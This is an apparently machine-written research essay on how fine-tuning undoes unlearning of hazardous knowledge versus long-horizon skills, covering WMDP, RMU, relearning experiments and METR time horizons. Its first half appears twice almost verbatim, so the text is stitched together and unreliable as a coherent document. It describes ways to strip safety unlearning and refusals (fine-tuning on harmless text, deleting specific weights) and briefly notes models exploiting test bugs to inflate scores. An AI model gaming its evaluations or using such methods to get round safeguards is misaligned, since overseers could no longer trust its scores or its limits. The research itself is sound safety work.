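# Why fine-tuning restores hazardous knowledge faster than hazardous long-horizon skills

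## What fine-tuning changes, and what counts as knowledge or skill

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained AI model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. A hospital might fine-tune a general language model on its own discharge letters so that it drafts new ones in the house format. Researchers have found that when they fine-tune a model whose developer has tried to make it safe, dangerous facts that the developer suppressed can come back within minutes or hours, but the model's ability to carry out a long dangerous task from beginning to end often barely improves.

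Whether that contrast holds, and why, matters to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets and that determine what the model outputs. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. A developer who keeps the weights and sells fine-tuning as a service can check what customers want to train on. As Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The WMDP Benchmark*, the developer can also apply unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model, after the customer's fine-tuning and before the model goes into service. A developer who publishes the weights can't do this to the versions other people fine-tune. That developer could take comfort in the claim that fine-tuning restores facts but not skills if it were true in general, but relying on it would be dangerous if it were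 true only of the cheap fine-tuning people have tried.

### Pretraining, imitation and reward

In pretraining, a developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts each next word a little better. For example, the adjustment makes "Lisbon" a more likely prediction after "the capital of Portugal is". Most of a language model's factual knowledge comes from this stage.

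Supervised fine-tuning uses the same training process as pretraining, but on different text. For example, a bakery might collect three hundred customer emails with good replies and train a model to imitate the replies. Each pair is a demonstration, a recorded example of a task done well. Demonstrations can be much longer, such as a full record of someone repairing a broken spreadsheet, with every command and the output it produced.

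Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts at a task instead of on worked examples. The developer builds an environment (a simulated workplace, such as a terminal with files), puts a broken spreadsheet in it, and writes a check that passes when the totals are right. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the actions in the successful ones more likely. This works only where someone can write such a check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), RL has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a machine can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. RL also needs some attempts to earn at least partial credit, because otherwise there is nothing to reward.

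Developers use both methods themselves in what they call post-training, at far greater scale than most outsiders could afford. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that capability improvements increasingly come from such techniques. Everyone therefore agrees that further training can build new skill, but they disagree about how much of it a given outsider can get and at what cost.

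### Willingness, knowledge and skill

Fine-tuning can change a model's willingness, knowledge or skill. Suppose someone asks the bakery's model about sales tax. If the model declines because its developer trained it not to discuss tax, it lacks willingness. If it answers but gets the rate wrong, it lacks knowledge. If it gives every rate correctly but does the year's accounts badly, it lacks skill.

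The easiest thing for fine-tuning to change is a model's willingness to answer. Refusal removal is fine-tuning that makes a model answer requests it was trained to decline. It doesn't have to teach the model new facts, because the model may already be able to produce the answers. Hazardous knowledge means facts that could help someone cause severe harm, and researchers usually test for it with single questions. Long-horizon skill means the ability to finish a task of many dependent steps, noticing and fixing errors along the way.

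Refusal, missing knowledge and missing skill are easy to confuse from a model's outputs. A model may leave a question unanswered because it declines or because it doesn't know the answer, and it can fail a long task because it lacks one fact rather than the skill. If a score rises after fine-tuning, the experimenter still has to work out which of the three changed.

### One question against fifty steps

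Closing a small firm's yearly accounts might take fifty steps, each using figures from the step before. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and we assume (unrealistically) that errors are independent and never corrected, it finishes correctly with probability *p*⁵⁰. That is about 61% when *p* is 99%, and 8% when *p* is 95%. When *p* is 90%, which would be a respectable mark on a bookkeeping quiz, the model closes the accounts correctly only about 0.5% of the time.

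If the model gets 95% of steps right and also catches and fixes four out of five of its mistakes, only 1% of steps stay wrong, and its chance of finishing rises from 8% to 61%. It improves this much without knowing any more about bookkeeping. Models have been weak at repairing their mistakes. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows as something leading systems struggle with.

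By the same arithmetic, a model's accuracy per step can improve while its success rate on a long task barely moves. Suppose fine-tuning raises accuracy per step from 90% to 95%. The gain is plain on a quiz, but success on the fifty-step task rises only from 0.5% to 8%, and an experimenter who allows ten attempts will see no successes about 45% of the time. A further rise from 95% to 99% looks smaller on the quiz but raises success on the long task from 8% to 61%. Results on a long task may therefore stay flat through real progress and then rise rather suddenly.

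### Latent and missing abilities

Both knowledge and skills can be either latent or missing. An ability is latent if the model's weights store it but its ordinary behaviour does not show it, and missing if the weights do not hold it, so that training must create it. For example, suppose a model saw plenty of Portuguese during pretraining and its developer then trained it to reply only in English. Training on a few Portuguese examples will probably restore its use of the language, whereas a model that never saw Portuguese would have to learn it.

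Put the two distinctions together and there are four kinds of case.

| | Latent | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | Facts the model took in during training and no longer gives | Facts its training data never contained |
| **Long-horizon skill** | A capacity for long tasks that ordinary behaviour hides | Planning and error repair that training must build |

Comparisons of how fast fine-tuning restores knowledge and skills usually set latent knowledge, which the weights still hold, against skills the model never had. These two cases differ both in type and in whether the weights already hold the ability, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Testing latent skills and missing knowledge can. If the difference between knowledge and skill matters, a latent skill should return slowly even though the weights hold it, and new facts should be fairly easy to teach. If what matters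 is whether the weights already hold the ability, a latent skill should return quickly, and new facts should take real effort to teach. Relearning, the name for fine-tuning that brings unlearned knowledge back, covers only latent knowledge, which is one of the four cases.

There is a trap here. If "latent" simply means "whatever came back quickly", then the claim that latent abilities come back quickly is true by definition and explains nothing. The label needs independent support. Sometimes the training history supplies it, because the developer knows what went into the data. Repeated sampling before any fine-tuning can help too. Researchers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and a model that solves a task once in fifty tries plainly holds something that a model with no success in ten thousand tries may lack. (Why existing abilities should return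 faster at all needs a more formal treatment.)

The labels also apply to a particular model, and they go out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a cyber range, a simulated network where an attacker must chain together a series of steps. This takes much longer than a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a self-contained security puzzle solved by finding a hidden string. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had planted no attack path in the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would crack it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. The later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all twelve of its attempts, and the median run took about fifteen hours and cost $168. AISI tested versions without the guardrails against cyberattacks that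 OpenAI puts on its public models. So GPT-5.6 Sol lacked this long-horizon skill, or at least nobody drew it out, while GPT-6.2 Astra has it behind guardrails. If the weights of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra were public, an attacker would only need to change the model's willingness, because it would already have the skill.

### Measuring hazardous knowledge: WMDP

Most experiments on suppressed knowledge rely on one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Li and colleagues built this public set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which cost more than $200,000. Academics and technical consultants first worked out how someone might misuse a model in each field, then wrote questions that such a person would face in doing so. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

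The set uses proxy questions because a public list of dangerous ones would itself be a hazard. They cover knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to or a component of the dangerous material. Li and colleagues tested this substitution on 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Two open-weight models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about as well on those as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions stand in for more dangerous questions, but not that they stand in for dangerous projects.

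Each question has four answer choices, and the scorer counts the letter the model rates most probable as its answer. Written refusals don't affect the score, so the test mostly bypasses the model's willingness to answer. Blind guessing earns 25%. A model that knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. By this formula, Zephyr-7B's 65.5% in biology corresponds to knowing roughly 54% of the answers, and its 42.9% in cybersecurity to about 24%. These estimates are rough because a model can often rule out one or two options without knowing the right one.

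Li and colleagues say that a low score suggests a model lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. They say a high score does not mean the model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. The test also covers some short pieces of skill, since some of the cybersecurity questions require reasoning about source code and a few involve very simple exploits. None of the questions involves a long task.

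### Measuring long tasks: the time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measure of length. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

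P(success on a task of length *t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half. The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the model runs, and models usually finish several times faster than people do.

The fifty steps above fit METR's idea of a long task. Debugging a complex system also counts as long, because each fix exposes problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

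The fifty-step sum assumes that slips are independent, and METR's data contradict this. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Independent slips would have spread the failures far more evenly across tasks. Consistent failure on a task looks more like a sign that the model lacks something the task requires, and occasional success looks more like an ability that it has but uses unreliably.

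On 8 May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. On 20 November it published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A work week is therefore the best current estimate, but it is less certain than measurements up to 16 hours on the older tasks, because the report is second-hand and, as Faisal notes, the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates.

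Estimates from everyday work are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts its agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks in October at 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests a machine can score favour tidy tasks and so overstate what models do in real work. I can't reconcile an estimate of a week with one of a few hours without something like his explanation. A dangerous project has no clean instructions and no automatic check, so it is probably closer to messy real work than to these tests, though a computer intrusion may be tidier than a laboratory programme.

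## What fine-tuning changes, and what counts as knowledge or skill

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished AI model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. A hospital might fine-tune a general language model on its discharge letters so that it drafts new ones in the same format. Fine-tuning also works on models whose developers have tried to make them safe. Researchers have found that it can restore dangerous facts the developer suppressed within minutes or hours, but often barely improves the model's ability to carry out a long dangerous task from beginning to end.

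Whether that contrast holds, and why, matters to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets and that determine what the model outputs. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. A developer who keeps the weights and sells fine-tuning as a service has more options, such as checking what customers want to train on. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The WMDP Benchmark* that such a developer can also apply unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model, after the customer's fine-tuning and before the model goes into service. A developer who publishes the weights can't take that last step. That developer could be reassured if fine-tuning generally restored facts but not skills, but relying on this would be dangerous if it were true only of the cheap fine-tuning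 that people have tried.

### Pretraining, imitation and reward

In pretraining, a developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts its weights so that it predicts each next word a little better. For example, the adjustments make the model more likely to predict "Lisbon" after "the capital of Portugal is". A language model learns most of its facts at this stage.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same training mechanics as pretraining, but on different text. For example, a bakery might collect three hundred customer emails with good replies and train a model to imitate the replies. Each pair is a demonstration, a recorded example of a task done well. Demonstrations can be much longer than an email, such as a full record of someone repairing a broken spreadsheet, with every command and its output.

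Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts instead of a worked example. The developer builds an environment (a simulated workplace, such as a terminal with files), puts the broken spreadsheet in it, and writes a check that passes when the totals are right. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the moves in the successful ones more likely. This only works where somebody can write the check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), RL has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a machine can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. RL also needs some attempts to succeed, because if they all fail and the check gives no partial credit, training has nothing to reward.

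Developers use both methods in post-training, at a far greater scale than most outsiders could afford. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques of this kind. Further training can therefore build new skill, but it remains unclear how much a given outsider can gain, and at what cost.

### Willingness, knowledge and skill

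Suppose someone asks the bakery's model about sales tax. The model may decline because its developer trained it not to discuss tax. It may answer but get the rate wrong. Or it may give every rate correctly but prepare the year's accounts badly. These are failures of willingness, knowledge and skill, respectively, and fine-tuning can change any of them.

Refusal removal is fine-tuning that makes a model answer requests that earlier training taught it to decline. It requires less change than adding knowledge or skill, and it need not teach the model any new facts. Hazardous knowledge means facts that could help someone cause severe harm, and researchers usually test for it with single questions. Long-horizon skill means the ability to finish a task with many dependent steps, noticing and fixing errors along the way.

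Refusal, missing knowledge and missing skill are easy to confuse when judging a model by its behavior. A model may leave a question unanswered because it refuses or because it doesn't know the answer, and it can fail a long task because it lacks one fact needed partway through. If a score rises after fine-tuning, the experimenter still has to work out whether the model's willingness, knowledge or skill changed.

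### One question against fifty steps

Closing a small firm's yearly accounts might take fifty steps, each using figures from the step before. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of getting each step right, and assume (unrealistically) that errors are independent and the model never corrects one. Its chance of finishing correctly is then *p*⁵⁰. That is about 61% if *p* is 99%, 8% if *p* is 95%, and 0.5% if *p* is 90%, even though 90% would be a respectable mark on a bookkeeping quiz.

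If the model gets 95% of steps right and also catches and fixes four out of five of its mistakes, only 1% of steps stay wrong, and its chance of finishing rises from 8% to 61%. That improvement requires no extra knowledge of bookkeeping. Models have been weak at fixing their own mistakes. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among the things that leading systems struggle with.

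The phrase "barely moves" needs care, because the same arithmetic shows that a model can improve at each step with little visible change on a long task. Suppose fine-tuning raises accuracy per step from 90% to 95%. The gain is plain on a quiz, but success on the fifty-step task rises only from 0.5% to 8%, and an experimenter who allows ten attempts will see no successes about 45% of the time. The next four points, from 95% to 99%, are a smaller gain on the quiz but raise success on the long task from 8% to 61%. Success on a long task may therefore rise rather suddenly after a series of flat results.

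### Latent and missing abilities

Both knowledge and skills can be latent or missing. A latent ability is stored in the model's weights but does not show in its ordinary behaviour, while a missing ability is not in the weights and must be created by training. Suppose a model saw plenty of Portuguese during pretraining, and its developer then trained it to reply only in English. A few Portuguese examples will probably bring the language out again, whereas a model that never saw Portuguese would have to learn it.

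Put the two distinctions together and there are four kinds of case.

| | Latent | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Facts the model took in during training and no longer gives | Facts its training data never contained |
| Long-horizon skill | A capacity for long tasks that ordinary behaviour hides | Planning and error repair that training must build |

The observation that facts return faster than skills may come from comparing latent knowledge, which the weights still hold, with skills the model never learned. These cases differ both in the type of ability and in whether the model already has it, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Testing latent skills and missing knowledge can. If the type of ability matters, a latent skill should return slowly, while new facts should be fairly easy to teach. If it matters instead whether the weights already hold the ability, new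 facts should take considerable effort to teach and a latent skill should return quickly. Relearning, which is fine-tuning that restores unlearned knowledge, provides evidence about only one of the four combinations, latent knowledge.

Calling an ability "latent" requires evidence other than how quickly fine-tuning restores it. Otherwise, the claim that latent abilities come back quickly is true by definition and explains nothing. Sometimes the training history provides this evidence, because the developer knows what went into the data. Repeated sampling before fine-tuning can also help. Researchers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. A model that solves a task once in fifty tries clearly has some ability that a model with no success in ten thousand tries may lack.

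The labels also apply to a particular model, and they go out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a cyber range, a simulated network where an attacker must chain together a series of steps. This takes much longer than a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a self-contained security puzzle with a hidden string that proves someone solved it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had planted no attack path in the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would crack it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. The later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its attempts, and the median run took about fifteen hours and cost $168. AISI tested versions without the guardrails against cyberattacks that OpenAI puts on its public models.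 So GPT-5.6 Sol lacked this long-horizon skill, or at least nobody drew it out, while GPT-6.2 Astra has it behind guardrails. If the weights of such a model were public, an attacker would not need to train the skill and would only need to make the model willing to use it.

### Measuring hazardous knowledge: WMDP

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a common test of hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues built it as a public set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants worked out how someone might misuse a model in each field, then wrote questions that such a person would encounter in the process. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

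The questions are a proxy because a public list of truly dangerous questions would itself be a hazard. They cover knowledge that is a precursor to the dangerous material, a neighbour of it or a component of it. Li and colleagues checked the proxy against 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Two open-weight models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about as well on those as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions are a proxy for more dangerous ones, but it is no evidence that they measure the ability to carry out a dangerous project.

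Each question has four answer choices, and the model's answer is scored as the letter to which it assigns the highest probability. Written refusals don't count, so the score mostly doesn't depend on the model's willingness to answer. Random guessing scores 25%. If a model has learned a fraction *k* of the answers and picks at random on the rest, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. By this formula, Zephyr-7B's 65.5% in biology corresponds to having learned roughly 54% of the answers, and its 42.9% in cybersecurity to about 24%. These estimates are rough because a model can often rule out one or two options without having learned the right one.

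Li and colleagues write that a low score suggests a model lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. A high score does not mean the model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. The test also covers some short pieces of skill, since some of the cybersecurity questions require reasoning about source code and a few involve very simple exploits, but none of the questions involves a long task.

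### Measuring long tasks: the time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measure of length. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

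P(success on a task of length *t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model spends on them, which is usually several times shorter.

The fifty steps above are a long task in METR's sense. Debugging a complex system also counts, because each fix exposes problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

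The fifty-step sum treats failures as independent slips on equally hard tasks, and METR's data show that this is wrong. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Independent slips would have spread the failures far more evenly across tasks. Where the model fails every time, it looks more like it lacks something the task requires. Occasional success looks more like an ability it has but uses unreliably.

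On 8 May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports, citing The Information, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A work week is the best current figure above 16 hours, but it is secondhand, and Faisal notes that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates.

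The numbers are much lower for everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of its own research tasks lasting two to four hours and 35% of those lasting four to eight. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests a machine can score select for tidy tasks and so overstate what models do in real work. The gap between a week and a few hours is hard to explain without something like this. A dangerous project has no clean instructions and no automatic check, so it is probably closer to messy everyday work than to the tests, though a computer intrusion may be tidier than a laboratory programme.

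When time horizons are used to judge a fine-tuning run, the same proportional increase can reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The absolute values are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. This matters less when comparing one model before and after fine-tuning, since both horizons would shift together. Cheating could still distort that comparison. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated attempts that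 exploited bugs in the test or broke its rules. Fine-tuning against an automatic check could raise a model's score through similar exploits, with little gain in the skill the check was meant to measure.

### Fine-tunability is a curve

Fine-tunability is how far a model's dangerous capability rises for a given budget of fine-tuning data, compute and expertise. *C*(*b*) is the best score anyone could reach on a given test using a budget of at most *b*. *C*(0) is the released model's score, and *C*(*b*) can never fall as *b* grows, because someone with a larger budget can use only part of it.

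A single number cannot describe what fine-tuning restores, because two testers with different budgets can both measure correctly and reach different conclusions. Suppose, with invented figures, that $100 of fine-tuning raises a model's score on a knowledge quiz from 30% to 60%, and $100,000 raises it to 62%. On a long task, the same model scores 2% before fine-tuning, still 2% after $100, and 40% after $100,000. A tester who stops at $100 would conclude that fine-tuning restores knowledge but does not change skill. A tester who spends $100,000 would find that skill gained more.

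The budget also covers several different resources. A set of textbook passages may be enough to teach facts, while RL on long tasks needs environments, reliable checks and people who can tell when a training run has gone wrong. Someone with plenty of computing power but no such people may be stuck on the flat part of the curve. Every measured curve is a lower bound, since a different team with the same money might find a better method. AISI likewise presented its cyber range results as the models' minimum capabilities.

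## Unlearned hazardous knowledge that fine-tuning brings back

Li and colleagues published WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, together with a method for unlearning that knowledge. They also reported that fine-tuning undid the unlearning. Their result did not establish whether fine-tuning had taught the model the facts again or had uncovered latent knowledge, meaning facts that had remained in the weights.

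### Scrambling one layer

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer turns every word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) scrambles the activations at one fairly early layer, but only when the text is about a hazardous subject.

It does this by training on two kinds of text. On hazardous text, such as the research papers behind the biology questions, training pushes the activations towards a large random list of numbers that has nothing to do with the content. On ordinary text from Wikipedia, training keeps the activations close to what they were before. The later layers therefore receive noise when the subject is hazardous and their usual input when it isn't. In symbols, training minimises

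average over hazardous text of ‖*M*new(*t*) − *c***u**‖² + α × average over ordinary text of ‖*M*new(*t*) − *M*old(*t*)‖²

Here *M*(*t*) is the list of activations for word *t* at the chosen layer, in the new model or the old one. The random direction **u** stays fixed, *c* sets the size of the noise, and α sets how much weight training gives to keeping activations on ordinary text unchanged. The size of the noise matters more than its direction. An earlier version of the method, CUT, steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject, and Li and colleagues found that it worked only because it also made the activations larger.

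In the revised paper, which cut WMDP to 3,668 questions, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% in biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% in cybersecurity. Guessing earns 25%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But the unlearning was not very precise, since accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is no better than guessing.

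The unlearned models also withstood two attacks. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to extract the correct answers from the models' activations, but the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. They then ran an automated search for text strings that would make Yi-34B answer two hazardous questions. The search succeeded against the original model within 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

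But RMU had changed the weights of only three layers, and Li and colleagues suspected that it might obscure knowledge more than remove it. They used CUT, rather than RMU, to unlearn cybersecurity in another model, Mistral-7B, and then fine-tuned the model on the same collection of cybersecurity texts. Its accuracy recovered. They concluded that the method does not reduce the risk from open-weight models. They had designed it for developers who keep the weights and can apply unlearning after any fine-tuning.

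The result doesn't show whether the knowledge was latent, because the fine-tuning texts covered the same material as the questions. A model that had lost the facts could have relearned at least some of them from those texts.

### Training that leaves out the answers

An experimenter can rule out fresh learning by fine-tuning on text that doesn't contain the answers. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) picked 15 WMDP questions, found related public articles, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background. They made sure the paragraphs did not directly answer any test question. They fine-tuned the unlearned model on this text, then asked it 70 WMDP questions without the answer choices. A language model graded the written answers from 1 to 10.

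One model was unlearned with gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the hazardous text less probable. Its average grade was 1.27 after unlearning and 6.2 after the benign fine-tuning. Other unlearning methods did no better. In runs that unlearned Zephyr-7B by training a small set of added weights, the original model averaged 5.92, the unlearned versions between 1 and 1.67, and the relearned versions between 5.08 and 5.2.

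These grades are weaker evidence than they look. A language model grading for quality may give high grades to fluent but wrong answers. The unlearned model in the published sample was also producing broken strings of word fragments, so part of the rise in grades may just reflect the return of fluency.

A small experiment with first names avoids both problems. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to memorise lists of names in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony". They unlearned the lists until the model no longer produced the pair, then retrained it on lists cut off at "Anthony". The model began to write "Mark" after "Anthony" again. The retraining lists never included that pair, so the association must have survived the unlearning.

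How well the pair survived depended on how strongly the model had learned it. After the longest retraining, the model produced the pair in every test if the original lists had repeated it seven times, in 97% of tests if they had repeated it five times, in 23% if three times, and in none if it had appeared once. Facts that appeared only once or twice in the pretraining data may therefore be harder to bring back this way than facts that appeared often, which could matter for obscure hazardous details.

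Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, applied the same idea to RMU by fine-tuning the Zephyr-7B model that had undergone it. They used several kinds of text, including biology papers from which Li and colleagues had excluded the hazardous topics. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions, and the unlearned model scored 29.9%. Fine-tuning on ten passages of the harmless biology text raised the unlearned model's score to 61.6%.

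That rise amounts to about 400 more correct answers out of 1,273. Ten passages chosen to have almost nothing in common with the questions can't contain 400 answers, so nearly all of what came back must already have been in the weights. It is also unlikely that fine-tuning merely repaired a damaged model, because RMU had left general accuracy almost unchanged at 57.1%.

Łucki and colleagues got a similar result without further training. Accuracy rose to 54.0% after they deleted the 0.9% of weights they had identified as responsible for the unlearning, even though deleting weights adds no facts.

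To compare unlearning with refusal, they also trained a third copy of Zephyr-7B to decline questions on the hazardous topics. Fine-tuning on ten harmless passages raised its accuracy from 27.9% to 57.0%, a slightly smaller recovery than that of the model that had supposedly unlearned the material. In practice, RMU had worked more like refusal training than like removal of knowledge.

### The wrapper account

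Ten harmless passages may be enough because fine-tuning usually leaves a model's existing abilities intact, as Jain and colleagues argued in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023). In their account, fine-tuning adds a thin "wrapper" on top that alters whether and how those abilities show. They used small models and artificial tasks, such as counting how often a letter occurs in a string, so that they could know what each model was able to do. Fine-tuning could make an ability seem to vanish, but removing a few weights or training a little more brought it back.

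On this account, the Portuguese-speaking model that learned to reply only in English had merely gained something like a rule about which language to use. Further training only has to disturb that rule for the model to reply in Portuguese again, and the training data may not need to contain any Portuguese.

This account fits what Łucki and colleagues found. If unlearning is a wrapper, training on nearly unrelated text can remove it, and so can deleting the right 0.9% of the weights. Łucki's group tried deleting weights because Jain and colleagues had shown that doing so could reverse fine-tuning.

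Jain and colleagues hid and revived procedures, not facts. If the wrapper account holds for large models, a long-horizon skill that fine-tuning has only hidden should return about as easily as a fact. Fast relearning would then be evidence that the unlearning was shallow, not that knowledge is easier to restore than skill.

Light fine-tuning tends to produce only a wrapper, but some unlearning goes deeper. Łucki and colleagues also tested negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model away from the hazardous answers. Fine-tuning on five hazardous passages restored the RMU model to 62.4% but the NPO model to only 47.4%. The NPO model recovered fully after 1,000 harmless passages, so it still had the knowledge, though recovering it was harder.

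### Newer methods and an independent test

These experiments are now dated. They used small models, and researchers have since proposed many more unlearning methods, some of which they describe as robust. In the broadest recent comparison, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied twelve methods to four models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. They then took the models produced by eleven of the methods and fine-tuned each on a small sample of the hazardous texts, with the same budget each time.

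On Llama-3.1-8B, which originally scored 69.8% on the biology questions and 65.7% on general knowledge, they got these results:

| Unlearning method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after relearning | General knowledge after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 61.4% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% |
| SimNPO | 50.2% | 69.7% | 60.8% |
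| DPO | 64.1% | 69.8% | 64.1% |
| ATU, Obliviate, RSV | 69.8–70.5% | 70.5–70.7% | 65.7–65.9% |
| LoKU+FILA, gradient ascent, gradient difference | 23.4–24.7% | 24.7–27.2% | 24.0–26.8% |

Relearning reversed nearly all of the effect of every method that had removed some hazardous knowledge and left a working model. RMU had lowered the biology score by 36.9 points, and relearning restored 36.5 of them.

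Fine-tuning restored little accuracy in the last two rows, but neither row shows successful unlearning. ATU, Obliviate and RSV had removed nothing, so there was nothing to restore. The three methods in the bottom row had damaged the model so badly that it was guessing on ordinary questions as well. To interpret a low recovery score, readers also need to know how much hazardous knowledge the unlearning removed and how well the model still does on everything else.

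A high recovery score can also mislead when unlearning has damaged the model's general ability. Gradient ascent on Zephyr-7B cut general accuracy from 60.4% to 26.3%. Fine-tuning then raised it to 54.5%, and raised hazardous accuracy, averaged over biology and cybersecurity, by 16.5 percentage points. Most of the apparent recovery in hazardous knowledge therefore came from repairing the model's general ability.

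The proportions support this reading. The model regained about 83% of the general knowledge it had lost but only about 55% of the hazardous knowledge, even though the fine-tuning used hazardous texts. If fine-tuning had specifically restored the hazardous knowledge, we would expect the reverse. An attacker might not care about the distinction, since the repaired model does answer more hazardous questions than the damaged one. But it matters for judging whether an unlearning method removed its target, because this method had damaged general and hazardous knowledge together.

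Ataee and Triantafillou also measured how far unlearning had changed the weights' sensitivity to hazardous text, related harmless text and Wikipedia. Even a large change confined to hazardous text does not prove that the knowledge is gone. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU came closest to that pattern, and relearning almost completely reversed its effect. Across the eleven methods, larger changes on hazardous text were associated with more recovery (rank correlation 0.65). Part of that correlation is unsurprising, because a method that suppresses more knowledge leaves more to recover.

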